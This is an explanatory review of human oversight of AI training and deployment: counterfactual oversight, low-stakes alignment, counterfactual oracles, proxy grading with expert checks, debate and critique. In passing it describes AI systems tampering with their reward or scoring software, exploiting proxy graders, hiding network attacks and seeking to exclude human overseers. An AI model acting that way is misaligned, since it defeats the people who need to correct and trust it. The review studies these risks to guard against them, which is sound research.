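Besides lowering the cost, Christiano's scheme lets people think for longer. The machine doesn't wait for a person's answer before acting, so it can act within seconds while the person spends hours on the same question. A group could also take the person's place. The system would then predict the group's considered judgment, which may be better than one tired reviewer's quick decision.

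People also don't have to write down everything they care about. If circumstances change, a good predictor can anticipate how people's judgments would change.

Christiano argues that when the predictor is strong, any failure either comes from a wrong prediction or would also have happened with a human in charge. A weak predictor may make mistakes that a person would have caught, but these come from misjudging what the person wants rather than from pursuing a different goal.

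He also suggests a test in which researchers record the circumstances of a decision and have people deliberate about it at length. They then compare how well an AI and a person deciding quickly predict the conclusion. Anthropic's study of permission prompts was similar, except that its correct answers came from planted dangers instead of long deliberation. Its classifier did far better than the testers, so a predictor can beat a hurried human at least when the danger is clear.

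### How it differs from ordinary training data

Developers normally collect and label data, train a model, and then deploy it. Conditions may then change, or the model may have learned a pattern that held only in the training data. For example, a trading model might have learned from years in which a certain kind of company was always safe to buy. The usual remedies are to keep collecting data during use and to make the training data resemble the cases the model will be used on.

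Christiano describes counterfactual oversight as the full version of these remedies. People label a random subset of the live cases, and training continues on those labels. He expects less demanding methods to be enough in most situations, but he thinks the full version is valuable because it shows that some problems of supervised learning need not become insurmountable as systems grow more powerful.

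Developers can also combine rare human judgments with a cheap signal that is available every time. In another essay on Arbital, Christiano proposes giving the system the cheap reward *R* in every case. In a random share *ε* of cases, an overseer also produces a careful rating *A*, and the system receives a correction:

$$\text{correction} = \frac{A-R}{\varepsilon}$$

Dividing by *ε* makes up for how rarely the correction occurs, so the average reward equals *A*. Suppose a coding assistant earns +1 when users keep its code, but the code has a hidden security hole for which an expert would give −1. If experts review 1% of cases, 99 out of 100 such cases earn +1 and one earns 1 − 200 = −199. The average is −1, the same as the expert's score.

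At a consultation rate of 0.001%, the correction would be −200,000 in one case in 100,000. The average would still be right, but such rare, large rewards would make training erratic. Christiano therefore suggests training a model to predict the careful rating and using people only to correct that prediction. The smaller the model's typical error, the less often developers have to consult people. Developers could also choose the most informative cases for review, though they would still need to include some at random to find mistakes nobody thought to look for.

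Christiano argues that a system with a good understanding of the world could learn what people want from very few ratings, because it could predict most of the others. He thinks the minimum consultation rate depends on adversarial errors, in which something actively exploits a weakness in the predictor, rather than on how much information the ratings contain. He presents the argument for learning from few ratings as informal, and he hasn't tested it on such a system.

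### How wrong can a prediction be?

In the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano defended the predictor against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected small flaws in such designs to be far more dangerous than Christiano did. They were debating a "genie", an AI that carries out limited orders from people. Christiano imagines a genie that behaves safely when it consults humans, then replaces nearly all the consultations with predictions. He claims that this "pseudo-genie" can fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would also have failed.

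Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepts this claim but doubts that the predictions would be accurate when it matters most. In his example, a person can see inside ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" about the tenth, which contains white ones. The prediction is reasonable given the AI's data but obviously wrong to the person. Human values may contain similar surprises that earlier judgments don't reveal.

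Small errors can also add up. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of raising an important objection each time the system consults them. Over 100 independent consultations, the chance that they raise it at least once is 63%. A predictor that always gives the most likely response would never raise it. Yudkowsky worries about this kind of gradual divergence, especially over a million simulated rounds in which no real person intervenes. He also points out that someone who hasn't followed the previous 99 exchanges may respond differently from someone who has.

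Christiano thinks a classifier could flag most instructions that a person would have even a 1% chance of objecting to vigorously. This would reduce the problem but could also block many actions that most people would accept. He also argues that most errors about people would be harmless, since a system may make many small errors about a user's preferences and still correctly predict that the user doesn't want to die. Yudkowsky replies that a powerful search for plans may find one that a person would approve by mistake and that would kill them. A better predictor wouldn't help in that case, because the system would already have predicted the approval correctly.

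Christiano considers the alternative, actually consulting a person, impractical. If a system needs a person for every longer-term decision, and that person needs advice from other AI systems that each need a person too, the human effort can grow exponentially. Both sides have a serious point, and they disagree partly about how good predictors will be.

### Counterfactual oracles

An "oracle" is an AI that only answers questions, but its answers can still affect the world. If people trust an oracle that predicts a company's share price will fall to zero, investors and customers may leave, and the company may go bankrupt. The oracle then gets a perfect score for a prediction it helped make true. To prevent this, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which learns only from randomly chosen episodes in which nobody reads its answer before the true outcome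 is known.

Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that counterfactual oracles are closely related to Christiano's proposal. Both keep learning during use from a random sample that the system can't predict. The oracle design also requires that the system's answer can't influence the label. Live feedback usually lacks this protection, because people rate a chatbot's reply after reading it and may have been flattered or misled by it. A reviewer who writes a judgment before seeing the model's answer avoids that influence but has to do more work.

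*Problems with counterfactual oracles* raises the objection that learning becomes extremely slow if only a tiny share of episodes is used for training. Giving the oracle a reward of zero in all the other episodes could also teach it the wrong lesson. The reply is to skip learning in those episodes and to train the oracle before deployment, so that the random episodes only have to keep it up to date. This answers the objection about speed, but rare errors are still just as hard to sample.

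Another objection came from Alex Turner, also an AI safety researcher. Turner argued that a capable oracle might tamper with the software that scores its answers, since that software is a physical system the oracle may be able to affect. Dai had thought that a simple automatic comparison with an independent label would be secure. Christiano replied that the training procedure wouldn't reward such tampering, so the danger is that training produces a model with an unintended goal. Dai later concluded that even a model whose goal was to match its answer to the label might try to change the label. To avoid this, the model would have to act as if it had no influence over the label, and Dai wasn't sure that training could reliably produce such a model.

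### Keeping the human in the loop

Christiano's most important caveat is that, under any kind of oversight, a flexible system with a motive to exclude people would have many opportunities to do so. Designers must therefore either make this impossible or make sure the system has no such motive. Random consultation does neither. It adds the predictor as another point of failure, which Christiano considers minor because the communication channel and the person's understanding can already fail. He also expects people to be able to examine a system's plans in more detail, including plans that might exclude them, when oversight takes less of their time.

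A later training method called MONA tries to remove one such motive. A guest on the podcast AXRP (2025) explains that MONA doesn't pass future rewards back to earlier actions. So an agent gains nothing in training from an action whose only benefit is to make later rewards easier to get, such as tampering with its reward signal. Instead, an overseer rates each action on how good it seems for the future. MONA doesn't solve the problem of mistaken ratings, because an agent can still be rewarded for winning approval by bad means within a single step.

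The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a page about a $50,000 grant for Christiano's research, describes two open problems. The first is how to keep the system from causing harm when it predicts the person wrongly. The second is how to enable the person to judge matters too complex to understand without help.

### When no single mistake matters much

Christiano's later essay *Low stakes alignment* describes a setting in which rare errors matter less. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, only about the average over a long period, and developers can collect new feedback and retrain the system well before errors add up to serious harm. When conditions change, the system may perform badly for a while, but training on new cases corrects it.

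The mathematical version compares the system with an aligned model, one that tries to do what people want. Let *U*<sub>t</sub>(*y*) be the expected value of taking action *y* at step *t*, assuming that all later decisions are good. If *y*<sub>t</sub> is the system's action and *y*\*<sub>t</sub> is the aligned model's, the total loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\right]$$

Christiano's goal is to keep this loss to the order of

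$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

Here *ρ* is the most that one decision can matter, *k* is the number of decisions before feedback can change the system, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Because the loss grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks with use. Suppose *ρ* is $1, *k* is 1,000 and the constant factor is one. The average loss per decision is then at most 10 cents after 100 million decisions and 1 cent after 10 billion.

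Mathematicians can prove such a limit for simple "convex" problems, in which training can't get stuck at a poor solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so Christiano relies on an informal argument that neural networks should behave similarly. He also assumes the feedback measures the value of each action correctly.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update partly fits the low-stakes pattern. Restoring the previous version within days limited the harm but couldn't undo impulsive decisions users had already made.

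### Irreversible actions

If a single decision could cost $1 million instead of $1, the limit after 10 billion decisions would rise from 1 cent to $10,000 per decision. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its customer records, retraining the agent won't restore them. Christiano's definition also excludes situations where AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people, because developers might then be unable to retrain them.

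Operators can sample high-stakes decisions more often. Suppose software flags 100,000 of the billion daily decisions, and people review 10% of those. This adds 10,000 consultations a day and doubles the daily cost to $100,000. If the 1,000 daily errors in the earlier example were all among the flagged decisions, people would see about 100 of them a day instead of one every 100 days. But the software has to recognise high stakes in advance, which is hardest for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Reviewing more decisions afterwards also doesn't reverse them.

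Irreversible actions therefore need a check before they happen. In Anthropic's sample of agent actions, about 0.8% were irreversible. If software could identify them reliably, having a person paid $20 an hour spend one minute checking each would add only 0.27 cents to the average cost of an action. The harder problems are recognising those actions, waiting for a reviewer, and keeping the reviewer attentive.

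### Accurate feedback is the remaining problem

Even when stakes are low, retraining corrects only the errors that the feedback identifies. If reviewers can't see a security hole, more of their ratings will only teach a model that such code is acceptable. Christiano therefore thinks the main difficulty in the low-stakes setting is finding a good objective, meaning a good way of rating actions. He warns that things could still go badly wrong through many small changes, each too complex for people to understand.

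This makes live feedback dependent on scalable oversight, which is meant to produce sound judgments of work that people can't easily evaluate. Christiano requires the rating to reflect everything people value, as far as the system being rated can tell. If the system knows about a flaw that the overseer can't find, training can reward it for leaving the flaw in place.

An overseer could give a low rating to anything they don't understand. In an exchange about how to design rewards, Christiano objected that this would prevent a system from using actions that work well for reasons too complicated to explain. The system would then be less useful than a competing system without this restriction. If the overseer instead approves actions because similar ones seemed to work before, the system may learn to appear successful. For example, a system rewarded when no attack on a network is visible might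 learn to hide attacks instead of stopping them.

One later reviewer of *Low stakes alignment* thinks that existing techniques have mostly solved this version of the problem. Meta's and OpenAI's experience with user ratings suggests otherwise, at least for the feedback that companies can collect most cheaply.

Christiano would spend much more on each judgment. An overseer might take several hours to judge a decision that the system made in a minute, and put hundreds of questions to AI assistants as capable as the system. This is affordable because humans judge only a random sample of decisions. At $20 an hour, a three-hour judgment would cost $60, so 10,000 a day would cost $600,000, or 0.06 cents for each of the billion decisions, before the cost of running the assistants.

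## Few expert judgments: online feedback on hard-to-grade tasks

Christiano's overseers could spend hours on a judgment because they judged so few decisions. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much a small number of careful judgments can improve a model on tasks that have no answer key. They trained models to write short stories and to plan research experiments. Experts can judge such work well, but they can't read the 100,000 or more outputs that a model may write during training.

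### From critiques to a cheap grader

In the first task, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on 500 suggested topics. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment, in enough detail for a researcher to finish it in about a week. Larger Claude Opus models, rather than people, served as the experts. They wrote a critique of each output they judged, then gave the output a score from 0 to 100.

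The training loop works like this:

1. The expert judges a batch of the model's outputs.
2. The researchers use these judgments to improve a proxy, a cheap reward model that stands in for the expert. It starts as a copy of the small model they are training.
3. The small model trains on the proxy's scores.
4. Training stops when the expert's scores start to fall, even if the proxy's are still rising.
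5. The expert judges new outputs from the current model, and the loop returns to step 2.

Ye and Benton improved the proxy in two main ways. In one, Opus compared ten of its own gradings with the proxy's and wrote a rubric (detailed grading instructions) for the proxy's prompt. In the other, they fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.

### When to stop training

A proxy's scores can match the expert's on ordinary stories but be too high on unusual ones. Training moves the model towards the overrated stories, which leads to over-optimization. With the original proxy, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps.

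An output's advantage is its score minus the average score of the outputs for the same prompt. A small training step changes the average expert score by roughly

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta \times \mathbb{E}\left[A_{\text{expert}} \times A_{\text{proxy}}\right]$$

*η* is the step size, and the two *A* terms are the advantages according to the expert and the proxy. Suppose the proxy gives four stories 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the expert would give them 50, 60, 70 and 80. The average product of the two advantages is 125, so training on the proxy's scores should also raise the expert's. Several hundred steps later, four new stories again get 60, 70, 80 and 90 from the proxy, but the expert would give them 70, 70, 70 and 50. The average product is now −75, and further training makes the stories worse.

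In practice, this estimate usually predicted further gains even while the expert's scores were falling, possibly because a model can suddenly start to write incoherent or overlong text. Measuring how well the two graders agreed also took about 1,000 expert judgments.

The rubric version of the loop therefore has the expert judge about 100 new outputs after every 50 training steps, and training continues unless their average score has fallen by a standard deviation or more since the last check. Qwen writes 3,200 stories in 50 steps, so the expert sees about 3% of them. Ye and Benton checked this often because they found over-optimization difficult to reverse. Their fine-tuned proxies were harder to exploit, so they updated those at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps.

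Without such checks, a good proxy score can hide serious damage. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models against a weak reward model. The trained models often won over 90% of the reward model's comparisons, even when their accuracy on general tests had fallen by more than ten points.

### Why old judgments lose value

The first judgments cover only stories by the untrained model, so they become less useful as training changes how it writes. Cursor's records of an earlier version's suggestions have the same problem. To test this effect, Ye and Benton took the fine-tuned proxies from successive rounds and used each to train a fresh copy of the original model.

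All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well at first, but after several hundred steps, those from later rounds agreed better. Training on the second- or third-round proxy brought the model to the same level as training directly on the expert's scores, but training on the first-round proxy didn't. The later proxies had also learned from more judgments in total, so part of their advantage may come from the amount of data rather than its freshness.

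Companies that buy human comparisons face the same problem. Lambert warns that the data often goes stale and is wasted if a team can't train on it right away.

### How much the judgments achieved

Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. Ye and Benton report what share of this gain each cheaper method achieved, and how many fewer expert judgments it needed:

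| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the task prompt, with no training | 0% | 25% |
| Original proxy, with expert checks for when to stop | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with rubrics | 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, smaller batches | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, largest batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

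The rubrics helped with stories but not with research plans, where the original proxy did slightly better without them. For stories, new rubrics after the first update added little. Most of the expert judgments in this version were used for choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimization, since each rubric used only ten.

Fine-tuning was more reliable but needed a large first batch of judgments. With too few, the proxy agreed with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning. The smallest setting for stories started with 3,000 judgments and added 1,500 in each later round.

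The written critiques mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy on scores alone, using as many judgments as in the largest setting, over-optimization began within 200 steps of every update. Critiques alone worked as well as critiques and scores together. In the critique-only version, the proxy grades a story with the expert's critique in its prompt, then trains to give the same grading without the critique. Self-distillation from users' replies uses a similar idea, but it trains the model that writes the answers rather than the grader. Human experts who gave only critiques would not need to agree on what separates a 71 from a 74.

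Opus also graded the final results, so the gains show that the models learned to get higher grades from Opus. Ye and Benton didn't test whether human readers preferred the stories. They ran each method only once or twice, and repeated runs on the same data could differ noticeably.

### Choosing what to show the expert

Experts' time should go further if they judge the outputs that would improve the proxy most. One way to find these outputs is to measure the proxy's uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues do this by adding 100 small networks to the reward model, each separately predicting which response a person would choose.

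If all 100 networks give response A a 50% chance of being chosen over B, the responses are probably about equally good, and asking a person would do little to improve the reward model. If half the networks predict 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but the person's choice would show which half is more likely to be right. The system generates 16 responses to each prompt and shows a person the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. For one prompt, which asked whether a text was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

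Another principle, optimism, treats an uncertain option as though it were as good as it could plausibly be. An answer with an estimated score of 6, give or take 3, could be worth 9, so the system tries it before an answer estimated at 7, give or take 1. If the first answer scores poorly, its estimate falls and the system tries another.

Optimism can waste questions when people compare answers instead of scoring them. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this with a small example. Answer A is worth 1, while B and C are worth 0. The system measures every answer against A but has not yet asked anyone about A. Based on the feedback so far, B and C could both be much better than A, so the system favours them and asks a person to compare B with C. That comparison doesn't show how either compares with A, so B and C still look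 promising and the system keeps asking about them.

Li and Yan prove that one existing algorithm has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck in this way. The number of wasted rounds grows exponentially with the ratio of the highest possible reward to the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its original version. At a ratio of 10, the algorithm can be stuck for about 11,000 rounds.

Comparing every candidate with one fixed answer can fail too. If the fixed answer is worth 0 and two candidates are worth 10 and 8, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose each candidate over the fixed answer more than 99.9% of the time. Those results hardly distinguish the candidates, although the better one would win 88% of direct comparisons between them. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the model's newest version with one from the version before, so the standard rises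 as the model improves. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay in a simplified problem with a fixed list of answers, but they don't test it on a language model.

Experiments with language models disagree about how many judgments such methods save:

| Experiment | How the system chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Pairs with the most uncertain outcome | Fewer than 20,000 choices matched 200,000, partly because of frequent updates |
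| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Pairs whose quality could plausibly differ most | Matched or beat other methods with as little as a sixth of the data |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts with uncertain answers, then pairs with the largest predicted difference | No consistent gain over random choice |
| Ye and Benton | Outputs with varying proxy grades, or most disagreement with the expert | No better than random choice |

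AI models supplied the judgments in all four experiments. The results may differ partly because the experiments used different pools of responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) chose from the answers of 30 different models, so careful selection could help more. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the current model are already so relevant to its training that random pairs work nearly as well as selected ones. But Asghari and colleagues also used answers from the current model and still report large gains. A more important difference may be that Asghari and colleagues kept a separate reward model with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. Oh and colleagues had no separate reward model, and chose pairs by the size of the predicted difference rather than by how uncertain that prediction was.

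Ye and Benton tested selection only with proxies they improved through the prompt. Two prompts based on the same judgments differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average, which would hide a small benefit from selection. Choosing by disagreement doesn't save expert time either, because the expert has to judge the whole pool of about 100 outputs before the disagreements are known.

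Oh and colleagues did find one benefit of selection. The smallest Gemma model they tested sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs, losing about 10 to 12 points of general accuracy on average with two of the reward models. With selected pairs, it lost almost no accuracy, but each round took about 20 times as long. The extra time isn't worth it when a cheap AI model supplies the judgments, but it could be if selection saved thousands of hours of expert work.

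### What human experts would cost

Specialists who train AI models can earn $100 an hour or more, as Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, puts its average at $111, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (September 2026). The average for all AI trainers is $31. Mercor has offered poets up to $150, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites a Bloomberg report that some physicists were offered $170 and civil rights attorneys $400 in advertisements.

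Suppose a writer needs 15 minutes to read a 1,000-word story and write a useful critique. The story experiments would then have cost:

| Method | Expert judgments | Hours | At $111 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with rubrics | 3,000 | 750 | $83,000 | $113,000 |
| Fine-tuned proxy, smallest batches | 7,500 | 1,875 | $208,000 | $281,000 |
| Fine-tuned proxy, largest batches | 50,000 | 12,500 | $1.4 million | $1.9 million |
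| Direct training | 150,000 | 37,500 | $4.2 million | $5.6 million |

Ye and Benton give the first count, and the others follow from the savings they report. Direct training would take one person almost 19 years of full-time work. The smallest fine-tuning setting would achieve about 80% of the gain and cost less than half of the $500,000 that Lambert gives as an example of a smaller feedback contract.

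Research plans would probably take longer to judge. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for AI safety work open to US residents in December 2026. Medians on individual platforms ranged from $50 to $150. At $90 an hour and half an hour per plan, 10,000 judgments would cost $450,000 and 100,000 would cost $4.5 million. Experienced alignment researchers may well charge more than the median.

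These figures cover only the experts' pay. Mercor reports paying out over $4 million a day, and its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, so its customers may pay roughly a third more than the experts receive. AI developers may also be unable to buy as much expert work as they want. Mercor's chief executive says they want three to four times as much as the company can supply.

Human experts would also be slower than Opus. One later round in the smallest story setting needs 1,500 judgments, or 375 hours of work, so ten full-time writers would take about a week. If the model kept training in the meantime, the finished judgments would be about an older version.

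Scores from human writers are also likely to vary more than repeated scores from one model, because writers differ in taste. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 to 5 points. If using human writers doubled this noise, averaging it out would take four times as many judgments. Haiku may also have learned to imitate Opus more easily than it would a person, because both are Claude models. The savings in the table are therefore more uncertain than the hourly rates.

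### Running the loop on users' queries

A judgment in Ye and Benton's loop helps only later versions of the model, whereas a clerk's correction of a chatbot's draft improves that draft. Nobody uses the model in their loop while it trains. A company could run the same loop on a deployed model by sending experts a sample of users' queries and the model's answers, but several conditions would have to hold.

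The experts would need to know what the user wanted. Ye and Benton gave Opus the full instructions for each task. But a real conversation may leave out the purpose of the request or depend on files that the expert can't see. Users would also have to consent to strangers reading their conversations.

Each proxy in the study had only one task, but a proxy for a general assistant would have to grade many kinds of work, including contracts, recipes and computer code. A proxy trained on a writer's critiques of stories won't learn to spot an unenforceable clause. If 20 fields each needed their own experts and 7,500 judgments, at 15 minutes per judgment and $111 an hour, the cost would be about $4.2 million, the same as direct training for stories alone.

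Detecting over-optimization would also be harder. Suppose experts' scores for answers to varied queries have a standard deviation of 20 points. A company would need about 260 judgments of each version to detect a five-point drop, and 1,600 to detect a two-point drop, by the rule of thumb used for Cursor's A/B tests. At the same rate and time per judgment, 1,600 judgments would cost $44,000. Having each version answer the same queries would reduce the number of judgments needed.

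Finally, mistakes between checks would have to be easy enough to correct afterwards, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting. Ye and Benton could discard a bad checkpoint before anyone read its stories. A company that releases each version before experts have judged it would discover a bad version only after users had acted on its answers. It could instead keep the old version in service while experts judge the new version's answers to logged queries. If 1,600 judgments cleared a version that then answered ten million queries, the check would add about 0.4 cents to the cost of each query.

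## Helping the overseer judge: interactive oversight, debate and critique

Ye and Benton's training loop needs an expert who can recognise a good story or research plan. More feedback doesn't help when the overseer can't tell good work from bad. Several methods therefore make the judgment easier, either by splitting a hard decision into small ones or by using other AI systems to supply objections, arguments or partial answers.

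### Splitting a request into small choices

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, study people who describe software in plain language and leave an AI to build it. These users rarely state everything they want, and they struggle to check the finished product. The paper's system therefore questions them before it writes any code and turns their answers into a requirements document listing what the software must do.

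One request in the paper is for a Spanish-language news site aimed at readers in Peru and the rest of Latin America. The system handles it like this:

1. It turns the request into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as reliability), business rules and user experience. The overview branch contains product positioning, market analysis and the business model.
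2. It starts with product positioning and asks who the ideal reader is. The user ranks professionals who follow public affairs first, general readers second and young activists last, with a confidence of 0.8.
3. It asks where the site should invest most. The options are data journalism, investigations, expert analysis and comparisons between countries. The user picks data journalism, with a confidence of 0.9.
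4. It summarises these preferences and adds them to a running record.
5. It revises the rest of the tree to fit the record. In this case, it deletes market analysis.
6. It repeats the process for every remaining topic, and a model then writes the document from the full record.

The user can also answer "DontCare", which makes the system skip the topic or approach it differently, or "DontKnow", which makes it explain the question in simpler terms.

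The example also shows how much the system can build on a small answer. The summary includes a slogan about verifiable truth and advice to hire journalists who can analyse data, but neither appears in the published dialogue. If the user had misunderstood the question about investment, the mistake would have shaped the whole document. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that accumulated preferences can amplify early misunderstandings.

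### How well the questions worked

To measure success, the team needed to know what each user wanted. They had language models write a requirements document for each of a set of real websites, and treated that document as the user's hidden intention. For the news site, it described the Peruvian newspaper La República. DeepSeek-R1, playing a non-expert user, was given the hidden document and answered the system's questions. Another model then checked what share of the hidden requirements appeared in the new document.

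Over 37 test cases, the shares were:

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary chat | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% compares the tree with Gemini's ordinary chat, which had the lowest score in the table. The improvement over Google's coding tool, which asked no questions, is 19%, and the equivalent figure for Claude is under 4%. The tree did best in every row, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model.

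The team also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents. The share of requirements met rose from 34% to 66%, although the same model built and graded the sites.

The evidence from real people is thin. One hired non-expert worked through ten cases with GPT-5, using requirements the team supplied, and the scores rose as the person answered more questions. In a separate check on 272 questions, human annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the simulated user matched their agreed answers 68% of the time. This suggests that the simulation imitates someone with supplied requirements fairly well, but real customers aren't given requirements and may not know what they want until they see it.

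The method mainly helps users express preferences. A user can say which readers matter most, but that doesn't help her check whether the resulting code is secure.

### Training the questioner on "DontCare"

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to ask better questions. The reward for a conversation was

$$\text{reward} = -\frac{\text{number of "DontCare" answers}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

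Collecting this feedback takes no extra work, because users give it while they answer. Simulated users supplied it in the experiment, and the training covered only the first two branches of the tree.

With the same supporting models as in training, the overall share of hidden requirements met rose only slightly, from 52.7% to 53.6%. On the three branches left out of training, the average fell from 50.0% to 48.7%. With GPT-5 as the supporting model, the overall share rose from 61.6% to 62.9%. Adding rewards based on the hidden document raised the two overall results to 55.9% and 65.9%, but a deployed system has no hidden document to compare with.

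The reward could also teach the questioner to avoid "DontCare" by asking about colours instead of backups, because most people have an opinion about colours and few have one about backups. A real deployment would need some check that the questions still cover what matters.

### Critique

A critique points out flaws in an answer so that the overseer doesn't have to find them unaided. After the model answers, a second model (or another copy of the first) writes the critique, and the overseer checks its claims before deciding. This adds one model call and the time it takes to read and check the critique.

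Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming and logic puzzles, with weaker AI models as judges. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the answer and the first model's defence of it. Adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings, where it cut the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

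In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also stopped checking for themselves. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. It summarised what the critic said instead of testing it. With only five pairings, these conditions for success are plausible but not established.

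In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker and compared it with human raters on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

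Giving the raters help on those sentences raised it further, to 91.3%. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and did better with just its search results and quotations, which they had to interpret themselves. As raters gained practice, even this help stopped making a difference, and showing them the AI's verdict made them worse.

Raters in the experiment judged about 25 sentences an hour, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. At $20 an hour, rating every sentence would cost about $4.40 per sentence. Rating only the 280 uncertain ones would cost 64 cents per sentence, averaged over the whole set, or about $40 for each additional correct verdict.

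*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is more encouraging about people's ability to resist bad advice. In the study, reviewers used an AI assistant to check requests for court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. They sometimes relied on the assistant too much, but they still caught most of its mistakes. Each check concerned a specific requirement, such as the date of the last payment, which is much easier to verify than the quality of a whole research plan.

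### Debate

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge decides which is right. Ideally, each debater will expose the other's false claims, including ones the judge would never have noticed.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Each participant chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

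Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When they instead saw a single model argue for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the team weighted votes by the judges' confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Judges gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 for 28% of judgments, and three-quarters of those were correct. An operator could accept those judgments and send the rest to an expert, though a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

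AI judges had mixed results with the same debates. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The AI judges usually started with far more knowledge than the human participants, so they had less to gain.

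Theoretical work has looked for ways to keep long debates manageable for the judge. In the protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses, one model makes a chain of claims and an opponent can challenge any of them. The human has to settle only the disputed claim, so the number of human judgments grows more slowly than the task. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also splits a task into steps and aims to need few human judgments. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work as the smallest part of the transcript they must inspect to decide correctly, and finds this part can be very small. These are mathematical results about idealised judges. If both debaters know that a judge is biased on some topic, the dishonest one can steer the dispute towards that topic.

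### Amplification

Amplification gives the overseer copies of the model as assistants. The overseer divides a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer them, and the overseer combines the answers. Developers can then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved model serve as better assistants in the next round. Zhou and colleagues borrow the idea of splitting the task for their tree, but they have the human, rather than copies of the model, answer the small questions.

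Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested something close to a single round of this. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, which asked, for example, whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. In one condition, Gemini divided the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. With this help, the majority verdict of three people was correct 64.5% of the time, up from 62.5%.

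Despite this small average gain, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong by itself. It rose on the items Gemini got right, where a second opinion was least needed. Similarly, when Claude Sonnet gave people three candidate answers to choose from, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

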